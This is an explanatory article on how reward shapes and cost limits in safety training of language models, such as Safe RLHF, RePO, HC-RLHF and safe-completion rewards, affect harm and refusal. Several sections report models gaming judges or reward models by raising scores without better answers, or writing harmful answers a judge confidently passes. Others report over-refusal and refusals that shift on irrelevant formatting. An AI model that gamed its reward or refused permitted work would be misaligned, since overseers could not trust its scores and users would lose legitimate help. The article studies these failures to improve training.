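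A straight-line reward can also push the model toward blander writing or refusal, because an acceptable murder-mystery plot with a harm probability of 0.36 earns less than a refusal at 0.01. With a step reward, both earn 1, so the model can keep writing the plot. Developers who use a straight-line reward need another reward that discourages refusing legitimate requests.

The exceedance curve shows the share of answers at or above each possible cutoff. The area under it equals the average harm score, which is 0.507 for the ten chatbot answers in the first section. Training on the line, 1 − p, lowers this area, which a limit on average harm also controls. Training on a step at 0.5 lowers the curve's height at 0.5, but the rest of the curve can go up or down.

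None of these shapes accounts for severity if the judge's score measures only the probability of a harmful label. The calm advice to stop taking insulin, which scored 0.22, would earn 0.78 from the line and 1 from the step or the hinge. A developer would need a score that also reflects severity. OpenAI's safe-completion reward penalizes serious violations more heavily.

### The same judge with two rewards

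Lee and colleagues compared a pass-or-fail reward with a linear one using Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability of an answer to a fixed question. They asked it whether a response would meaningfully help cause harm, with p as the probability of yes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, for 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step. About 40% of the prompts were harmful. For those, one version of the training used 1 − p as the reward, and the other gave 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For all other prompts, both versions used the same graded reward for not refusing.

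They ran each version twice with different random seeds, which determined things like the order of the prompts. The table shows the results after the last step, with a slash between the two runs.

| | Original model | Probability reward | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: successful attacks | 28.7% | 4.0% / 15.3% | 16.3% / 16.7% |
| StrongREJECT: harmfulness score | 0.018 | 0.009 / 0.013 | 0.021 / 0.022 |
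| XSTest: refusals of safe prompts | 8.0% | 6.0% / 7.2% | 4.8% / 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard: refusals | 28.7% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% |
| AlpacaEval: wins against the original model | 50% | 22.7% / 34.1% | 27.5% / 33.9% |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain requests for harmful content, while XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard test over-refusal. AlpacaEval compares the helpfulness of answers to ordinary instructions. Both rewards made the model safer on HarmBench, but the final difference between them was large for only one seed. The probability reward had a clearer advantage earlier in training. After 100 steps, attacks succeeded 16.3% and 3.3% of the time with the probability reward and 30.7% and 18.3% with the pass-or-fail reward. After 200 steps, the rates were 3.7% and 1.3% with the probability reward and 23.0% and 7.0% with the pass-or-fail reward.

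The pass-or-fail reward did better on over-refusal in three of the four comparisons, which is consistent with the idea that a linear reward keeps pushing a model away from acceptable answers. Both rewards made the model less helpful, but adding a helpfulness term for ordinary prompts largely restored helpfulness under the probability reward. With this term, the model won 59.4% and 53.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with the original, and HarmBench attacks succeeded 1.7% and 3.3% of the time.

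With the pass-or-fail reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts gave no training signal because all eight rewards were equal, compared with 70% and 75% in the two probability runs. The model saw about 3,800 harmful prompts in each run, so it learned from roughly 300 groups with the pass-or-fail reward and about 1,000 with the probability reward. Many groups in the probability runs still had no signal, presumably because the judge often gave eight similar refusals exactly the same score.

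### Harm that the judge confidently passed

Before any training, Lee and colleagues also compared Jev with human labels on a standard test set to look for harm that Jev missed. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses but never confidently flagged a harmless one. A model trained against such a judge might learn to write more of the harmful responses that the judge passes.

The researchers counted a pass as confident if the harm probability was below 0.07. They used Qwen3Guard, which had no part in the reward, to identify harmful answers, and counted answers it labeled "controversial" as safe. The table gives shares of all answers to harmful prompts, in the first 50 steps and in the second half of training.

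| | All harmful answers | Harmful answers that Jev confidently passed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability reward, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability reward, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Pass-or-fail reward, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Pass-or-fail reward, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

The harm that Jev confidently passed rose by a statistically significant 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points with the pass-or-fail reward and fell with the probability reward. Measurements with a second reference model, gpt-oss, changed in the same directions, rising from 1.42% to 1.98% and from 1.49% to 2.16% in the pass-or-fail runs.

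The earlier example of seven refusals and one other answer suggests a possible reason. If the refusals score 0.01 and the other answer is harmful but scores only 0.06, the pass-or-fail reward treats all eight answers the same, while the probability reward still suppresses the harmful one. A graded reward can therefore discourage some of the harm that the judge misses, but only if the judge scores that harm at least slightly higher than a refusal.

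There are several reasons not to put much weight on these rises. Lee and colleagues ran the pass-or-fail version on only one model. When they used yes-or-no verdicts from a different judge, confidently passed harm rose on Llama, though not significantly, and fell on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Graded rewards don't reliably prevent this failure either. When the reward was a probability from another judge, WildGuard, confidently passed harm as judged by gpt-oss rose significantly in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

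The rise with Jev's pass-or-fail reward was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, about a tenth of the harmful prompts. It was 5.2 and 6.7 points there, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the others. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and measurements with gpt-oss showed no significant change on the health prompts.

Two annotators read 200 answers from the end of two probability-reward runs, and their agreement was only slightly above chance (0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Of the 18 answers that Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe and Jev confidently passed, only two received a final label of harmful. If the same share held for the pass-or-fail runs, the rises would shrink to about 0.2 points. But nobody checked answers from those runs, so the true size of the rises is unknown.

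The evidence for a difference in total harm is stronger. In the second half of training, Qwen3Guard labeled 12% to 17% of the answers harmful in the pass-or-fail runs and 3% to 4% in the probability runs. That gap is much larger than the one in confidently passed harm, and it agrees with the HarmBench results, which came from a different classifier. It is reasonable to conclude that this model learned to avoid harm faster with the probability reward, but it is less clear that it learned to exploit the judge with the pass-or-fail reward.

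### Training above and below a cutoff

An experiment on images shows more clearly what a model learns on either side of a cutoff. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw a box around an object in a photo. The reward was the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The researchers also trained models on two pass-or-fail versions of this reward, one requiring an overlap above 0.5 and the other above 0.75.

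| Reward used in training | Share of images with overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass above 0.5 | about 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass above 0.75 | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Graded overlap | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each model did well up to the cutoff used in its training and much worse beyond it. The model trained with a cutoff of 0.5 almost never drew an excellent box, because a barely acceptable box earned the same reward. Letting it draw more boxes per image during training did not solve the problem because, as the researchers point out, extra attempts can't restore information that the reward has removed.

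For harm, the order is reversed because lower scores are better. A model trained to keep its answers below 0.5 might write many that score 0.4, and then look unsafe when tested with a cutoff of 0.2. The image results suggest this could happen but can't show how often. Harm scores are also estimates that may be wrong, unlike the overlap between two boxes, which is measured exactly.

The graded result in the table depends on a special training method as well as on the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but the researchers' method, TailRL, maximizes

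the average over all cutoffs t of log P(reward > t)

The logarithm gives extra weight to cutoffs that the model rarely exceeds. A cutoff that the model exceeds 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight of one that it always exceeds. With only one cutoff, TailRL becomes the method used to train the pass-or-fail models, so the comparison in the table is fair.

GRPO did worse than TailRL when both used the same graded overlap reward, even on the easiest test. The pass-or-fail models matched TailRL on that test, so they did better on it than GRPO with a graded reward.

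In another experiment, models had to rewrite slow computer programs. A correct program earned a reward equal to its speedup, so copying the original earned 1. Although this graded reward was higher for faster programs, the model trained with GRPO learned the safe option of copying and received an average reward just below 1. The model trained with TailRL averaged 2.92.

### When a graded reward can be gamed

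A graded reward gives a model a reason to keep improving its score, whether or not the answers improve. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The scorer might be biased toward long or flattering answers. If a model can raise its score more easily by making answers longer or more flattering than by making them better, training will reward it for doing so. With a linear reward, any such increase in score raises the reward, but a pass-or-fail reward changes only if the increase moves an answer across the cutoff.

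In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model graded answers to math problems for correctness from 1 to 5, and those grades served as the reward. The grades soon rose sharply, but accuracy on a separate test peaked early. The model being trained had learned to get higher grades without solving more problems. The study did not test a pass-or-fail reward from the same grader, so it doesn't show whether a cutoff would have helped.

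In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for pass-or-fail rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to avoid false statements. The reward was 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a graded reward based on checking each claim separately, using GRPO for both.

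The share of false claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with the pass-or-fail reward and to 51.7% with the graded one. With the pass-or-fail reward, the model made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under the graded reward. Chen and colleagues argue that graded scores give partial credit for changes of style that mislead the checker, and that a pass-or-fail reward avoids this.

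One reward in that study checked whole answers for contradictions and the other checked individual claims, so the two differed in more than shape. Lee and colleagues used the same judge for both rewards, so their comparison isolates the effect of shape better. The tasks also differ. A statement that contradicts a reliable document is usually wrong, and a model can avoid contradictions by leaving out claims or admitting that it doesn't know. Harm is often a matter of degree, and people disagree about it, as Lee and colleagues' annotators did.

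A pass-or-fail reward doesn't remove errors by the judge. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that random errors weaken the signal by a factor of

1 − (share of bad answers passed) − (share of good answers failed)

This formula applies to GRPO without division by the standard deviation. If a judge passes 20% of harmful answers and fails 10% of acceptable ones, 70% of the signal remains. Random errors mainly slow training. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a model can learn which harmful answers the judge passes and write more of them.

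### False detail in a score

A graded reward can also mislead a model even when the judge ranks good answers above bad ones almost perfectly. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked reward models, judges trained to score the quality of answers, to grade replies to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct. One popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3, Farah −19.3, and Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year, −18.8. A model trained on those scores would learn to prefer singles champions, although the prompt gives no reason to.

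A reward model's discriminative ability is the chance that it scores a better answer higher than a worse one. Its specificity is the chance that it gives two equally good answers the same score. When score differences of up to 3 points were ignored, this reward model had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of only 25%.

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a cutoff can remove this false detail without losing any real information. Suppose there are only two kinds of answers. Harmful ones earn rewards between 0 and 0.5, acceptable ones earn rewards between 0.5 and 1, and all the variation within each kind is noise. An acceptable answer always earns more than a harmful one, but two acceptable answers almost never earn the same raw reward. A cutoff at 0.5 turns the rewards into 0 and 1, so answers of the same kind always earn the same amount.

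They also measure how well the raw scores could do if small differences counted as ties. Call the largest difference that counts as a tie ε, expressed as a fraction of the gap between the average scores of the two kinds. With evenly spread noise, the average of discriminative ability and specificity is

1/2 + ε − (3/4)ε²

The best possible value is 5/6, at ε = 2/3, while a cutoff in the right place scores 1. A misplaced cutoff creates new false differences. In the example above, a cutoff of 0.75 would fail half of the acceptable answers, so two equally acceptable answers would receive different rewards half the time.

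The proof explains why a pass-or-fail reward can work well, but its assumptions fit some tasks better than others. If harm has five real levels of severity, a single cutoff will erase differences that matter, wherever a developer places it. A cutoff also removes noise from scores far from it, but if many answers lie near it, a little noise in their scores can change their rewards from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

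For practical use, Viswanathan and colleagues recommend a method that can produce more than two reward values. They run the reward model many times with random parts switched off and measure how much each score varies. They then group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart and give every answer in a group the same reward. In one experiment, they mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Training on the raw mixture made the model optimize for style at the expense of following instructions, but grouping the scores largely prevented this. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, grouped rewards were never significantly worse than raw ones and were often much better.

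A coarser scale also helped in *CoRPO* (2025), which compared a four-level reward with a scale from 0 to 10. On tasks like those in training, the average score was 0.56 with the four-level reward and 0.37 with the finer scale. The model's chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts was slightly lower with the four-level reward, at 0.83 compared with 0.85.

For safety training, a reward with a few levels could separate refusals, borderline answers and clearly harmful ones without rewarding a score difference of 0.01 that may be noise. The levels would need to be fine enough to preserve any useful difference between a refusal and a harmful answer that the judge scores as barely harmful. Lee and colleagues compared only a full probability with a single cutoff, and they list rewards with three or five levels among the options they did not test.

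## Limits on average harm

Developers can also reward a model only for helpfulness and limit harm separately. Safe RLHF, which most later work builds on, limits the average harm score across many answers.

### How Safe RLHF works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a judge trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. Those preferences can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators also labeled an answer "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The annotators agreed with each other more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

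One model then learned to score helpfulness and another learned to score cost, which is a harm score that can be negative. The comparisons taught the cost model to give the more harmful of two answers a higher cost. The labels taught it to put unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below, using this formula:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cost))

A cost of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a cost of +5 to 0.993, and a cost of −10 to 0.00005. A threshold at a cost of 0 is therefore equivalent to a probability cutoff of 0.5.

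The original goal was to maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer a model might write. *Safe RLHF* replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximize average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d. If d is 2, the average cost must be −2 or lower. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for limiting the average and notes that many other methods also do this.

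To enforce the limit, training maximizes

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost + d)

where λ is a multiplier that acts as a price on harm. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness of 4 and a cost of 3, and another has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.2, the first answer is worth more, 3.4 compared with 1.4. With λ at 1, the second is worth more, 3 compared with 1.

The training program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the average is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the rule:

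new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, an average 2 above the limit raises λ to 1.22, and an average 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.82. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than an adjustable λ.

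The researchers applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its answers harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards, and found the final model more helpful. The researchers also collected new human judgments in every round and, from the second round, added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the limit on average harm alone.

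### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses two prompts to show the flaw in this limit. If a model's answers to them have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation". A third answer with a cost of +5 would bring the average to exactly zero, so the model would still meet the limit with two unsafe answers out of three.

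Compensation can go this far because costs have no lower bound, so a limit on their average doesn't cap the share of answers with high costs. A limit on average harm probability does cap the share of high scores, because a probability can't fall below 0. If the average probability is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can score 0.5 or higher.

The adjustable λ makes the problem worse. Once the average is below the limit, λ falls and training focuses mostly on helpfulness, no matter how many answers are still unsafe. Peng and colleagues tested this by further training a model whose average cost was already below zero but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer.

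Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), counts only costs above zero:

maximize average helpfulness − λ × average of max(cost, 0)

The two answers now contribute 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5, and the first can't offset the second. This penalty has the same shape as the hinge in the previous section. The program trains for helpfulness alone on safe answers and for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost on unsafe ones. λ grows up to a maximum as long as any unsafe answers appear, and it never falls.

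The table shows results for Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The helpfulness column gives the change in average score from the starting model. SACPO, another method that limits expected harm, trains on pairs of answers.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: start | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
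| Alpaca: Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca: SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca: RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama: start | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama: Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama: SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama: RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF let safe answers offset unsafe ones in a real model. Llama's average harm score was well below zero, but 23% of its answers scored above zero. RePO reduced that share to 9% and kept the model slightly more helpful than it was at the start. SACPO made Llama more helpful than RePO did, but barely half of its answers were safe.

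Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of max(cost, 0) alone, but RePO's λ also never falls, which could account for some of the improvement. The GPT-4 results are better evidence than the cost model's, because the same cost model also guided the training. RePO does better in the GPT-4 results too, but GPT-4 evaluated answers to mostly different prompts, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

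*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also uses a penalty that is zero below a limit, but it averages the costs before applying the limit, whereas RePO applies the limit to each cost and then averages. For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, averaging first gives a penalty of max(−2.5, 0) = 0, whereas RePO's is 2.5. Pandit and colleagues averaged first because they expected a limit on every answer to make training brittle. Their method avoids the need to adjust λ but still lets low costs offset high ones.

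### A high-confidence limit on the average

Developers estimate average cost from a sample of prompts, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. HC-RLHF, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keeps the limit on the average but adds a statistical guarantee. The developer chooses a limit τ and an acceptable failure probability δ, and the method aims to ensure that

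P(the returned model's true average cost is above τ) ≤ δ

It works in four steps:

1. Set some prompts aside for a final test.
2. Train on the others with a stricter limit, which adds a margin to the average cost based on how much the costs vary.
3. Have the trained model answer the test prompts, and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

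The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of test prompts)

With δ at 0.1 and many prompts, t is about 1.28. Suppose the test answers have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 10, and τ is zero. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is +0.11, which is above τ, so the developer gets no model. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.10, and the model passes.

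In 30 trials with a small model and δ at 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would occur about 4% of the time. Every candidate passed the final test, so these trials don't show how often a developer might end up with no model. In single runs on Llama-3.2-3B with five limits between 0 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

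The guarantee did not make the model less helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. It rated them less harmful 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. The method's main drawbacks are that some prompts must be set aside for testing and that it may not return a model.

HC-RLHF reduces the risk that a model passes because of a lucky test sample, but it still lets very safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. A model with harm scores of −10 on half its answers and +5 on the other half would average −2.5 and pass easily with enough test prompts. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not hold if people look for new ways to provoke harmful answers.

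### Comparing whole distributions of cost

One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every level, a draw from it is at least as likely to exceed that level. Lower harm scores are better, so a developer wants the reference model's scores to dominate the new model's. The new model's exceedance curve is then never above the reference model's.

Suppose a reference model's three answers have harm scores of −2, 0 and 4, and a new model's have scores of −10, −9 and 5. The new model has a lower average, −4.67 compared with 0.67, but its worst answer is more harmful. It fails the dominance requirement because it scores above 4.5 a third of the time and the reference model never does. If its worst answer scored 4 instead, the new model would meet the requirement, but that answer would still be unsafe. Dominance over an unsafe reference model is therefore a weak assurance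 of safety.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, used this idea in a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Exact dominance is hard to train for, so RAD ranks both models' costs from lowest to highest and compares them at each rank. It requires that

average of max(reference cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement. This formula ignores ranks at which the new model is worse. In the example above, the improvements are 8, 9 and 0, for an average of 5.67. If κ were 5, training would accept the new model even though its worst answer got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't certify dominance, but report that ranks with worse costs typically become rare as training proceeds.

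RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses only the worst answers, for example the worst tenth. The linear, power, exponential and Wang options use all answers but give more weight to worse ones. Value at risk (VaR) uses the cost at a single rank.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe. The HarmBench columns show how often GPT-4o-mini rated RAD's answer less harmful or more harmful than Safe RLHF's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

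| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench: less harmful | HarmBench: more harmful | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | similar |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% | lower |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | lower |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% | lower |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% | similar |
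| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | similar |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | similar |

Five of the seven weightings produced a higher share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, but equal weights and VaR did not. The power and exponential weightings had the best overall results. They gave more safe answers and did better on HarmBench, with no clear loss of helpfulness. Most of the other HarmBench differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

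The CVaR model had a higher average harm score than the Safe RLHF model but also a higher share of safe answers. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the Safe RLHF model, which gave a larger share of unsafe answers.

### One answer, the average or the share above a level

A limit of zero can apply to every answer's harm score, to the average score, or to the scores of all but a small share of answers. The table applies all three to invented sets of ten answers.

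| Costs of the ten answers | Every cost at or below 0 | Average at or below 0 | At most 10% above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at −1 | met | met (−1.0) | met |
| Nine at −10, one at +5 | not met | met (−8.5) | met |
| Five at −10, five at +5 | not met | met (−2.5) | not met |
| Nine at −1, one at +20 | not met | not met (+1.1) | met |

A model that keeps every answer within the harm limit also meets the limits on average harm and on the share of answers in violation. A model can meet either of those two limits and still fail the other. Frequent violations can leave the average within its limit if the other answers are safe enough, and a few very large violations can push the average over its limit while the share stays low, because the share doesn't depend on the size of each violation.

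Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share when they fine-tune a safe model for a new task. For each safety example, they measure how much the model's loss on the desired answer rises, and they allow at most 5% of examples to rise by more than 0.1. A count of violations gives training no slope to follow, so they replace each yes or no with a ramp:

max(1 + 10 × (rise − 0.1), 0) = max(10 × rise, 0)

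The average of this ramp must be at most 0.05, so the average of max(rise, 0) must be at most 0.005. If more than 5% of examples rose by more than 0.1, those examples alone would push that average over 0.005. The training rule therefore sets a strict limit on an average in which improvements count as zero, much like RePO's penalty. Entesari and Fazlyab report that the rule consistently outperformed existing defenses on three models whose new training data included many harmful examples.

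Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object that a limit on the share of violations counts them all equally, so a few can be arbitrarily large. They instead set a limit for each training example, with its own λ. For two examples with harm scores of −10 and +5, the first λ would stay at zero while the second would grow. Some limits may be impossible to meet, so the method can loosen them individually, with a penalty that grows with the square of the amount loosened. In tests on small models, the method reduced the largest violations while largely preserving performance.

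Even limits on individual training examples don't guarantee that a model will answer a new prompt safely, so a developer may still need a guard model to check its answers.

### When the cost score is wrong

All these methods depend on an accurate cost model. If the cost model gives calmly worded advice to stop taking insulin a cost of −5, that advice meets a limit on each answer and lowers the average. HC-RLHF's extra test prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a cost model that misjudges the same kind of answer every time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves a finished model unchanged and trades off helpfulness against cost as the model writes, but it still needs accurate costs.

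Dai and colleagues' cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, put 85.8% of test answers on the correct side of zero. Pandit and colleagues argue that the model's training can push safe answers above zero. Five answers to a prompt provide five safety labels but ten comparisons, and every comparison between two safe answers raises the cost of the slightly worse one. The model also seems to react to individual words. It rated as unsafe a refusal that called a request "dangerous and unethical".

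Pandit and colleagues had a Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts and scored its answers with two cost models. The original cost model passed only 94 answers, of which human experts judged 86 safe. Their own cost model, trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels, passed 786, of which the experts judged 714 safe, so the original must have failed at least 628 safe answers. Its strictness brought little benefit, because about 9% of the answers that each model passed were harmful.

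These results are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, who found that a Safe RLHF cost model passed 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's answers. Pandit's prompts included attempts to trick the model, but the gap is so large that the teams may also have applied the cost model differently.

False alarms can also distort training. In Safe RLHF, they raise the average cost and therefore λ, which pushes the language model toward unnecessary caution. RePO is more vulnerable because its λ never falls. If the cost model keeps flagging harmless stories about lock-picking, λ will keep rising until it reaches its maximum, unless the language model stops writing them.

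A cost model trained only on comparisons can learn which of two answers is worse, but not where zero belongs, because adding 3 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged. HC-RLHF's cost model was trained this way, so the zero threshold in its guarantee may not separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Labeling answers as safe or unsafe does fix the threshold, but a model trained only on those labels learns little about severity.

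HC-RLHF's final test could catch some of these errors if people, rather than the cost model, judged the test answers. One experiment set aside 4,000 prompts for this test, few enough for people to review. The test would then give an upper bound on the share of answers that people consider harmful, but training would still be affected by the cost model's mistakes.

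## Refusal as a yes-or-no decision about requests

A developer can also apply a cutoff before there is an answer to score. In refusal training, a model learns to judge each request, answer it in full if it seems acceptable, and decline it otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this approach fell short in OpenAI's earlier models and proposes judging the answer instead during training.

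### Full help or none

Two requests for the same information, worded slightly differently, can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, so one person gets a full answer and the other is refused. A cutoff on the request also leaves no room for an answer that gives only some of the detail.

Yuan and colleagues give a real example of two requests for the same figures for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One is worded like an engineering exercise, and the other is a blunter request for instructions. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the exercise in full and refused the blunt request in one sentence. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the figures even when the request was worded as an exercise. It pointed the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draw up a checklist of questions for suppliers.

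The cutoff can let harmful requests through and block legitimate ones. Someone planning harm could get the figures from o3 by choosing neutral words, while o3 would refuse a fireworks technician who asked bluntly. The problem is worst for dual-use requests, those for information with both legitimate and harmful uses, because their wording often reveals little about the purpose.

OpenAI's written policy used to draw the same kind of line, requiring the model to refuse requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such requests. Under the newer policy, the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a question about how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. The policy keeps one rule based on the request itself, which is that the model should refuse if a user states an intention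 to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

Companies also apply cutoffs in separate filters that can block a request before the model answers it. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that these filters cause over-refusal because many models would have given a warning or refused the risky request themselves. For models that process images as well as text, they propose instead using the model's internal signals to predict whether its answer will be harmful.

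Refusals can depend on details that have nothing to do with harm. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same forty digits in two formats. The model refused none of the requests when the digits were written without spaces, but 44% when there were spaces between them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a sure option. In one version of the task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did.

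### Three kinds of response and one reward

OpenAI calls its alternative safe-completion training. It begins with fine-tuning on examples in which the model chooses one of three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general information without details that someone could act on, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it
- a refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model won't help and suggests something else, if no part of the request is safe to fulfill

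To make these examples, the researchers give a reasoning model the request and the written policy, then record its reasoning and answer. A judge removes examples with unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the remaining examples without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the policy's content.

Reinforcement learning follows, with two scores for each answer. The safety score s is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it violates the policy severely or beyond doubt, and somewhere in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

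r = h × s

The table works through three requests with invented scores.

| Request | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do fireworks get their colors? | 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95 | 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60 | 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.30 |
| How do thieves get into modern cars? | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.35 × 1.00 = 0.35 |
| How can I steal my neighbor's car tonight? | 0.95 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40 |

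The full answer ranks highest for the question about fireworks, the partial answer for the one about thieves, and the refusal for the one about the neighbor's car. For the question about thieves, the partial answer ranks above the refusal if its own safety score is above 0.58, and above the full answer if the full answer's safety score is below 0.60.

Giving credit for alternatives matters for safety as well as politeness. A bare "I can't help with that" might have a helpfulness of 0.05 and so earn only 0.05. In the neighbor's car example, the model would then earn more for an unsafe partial answer (0.10) than for refusing.

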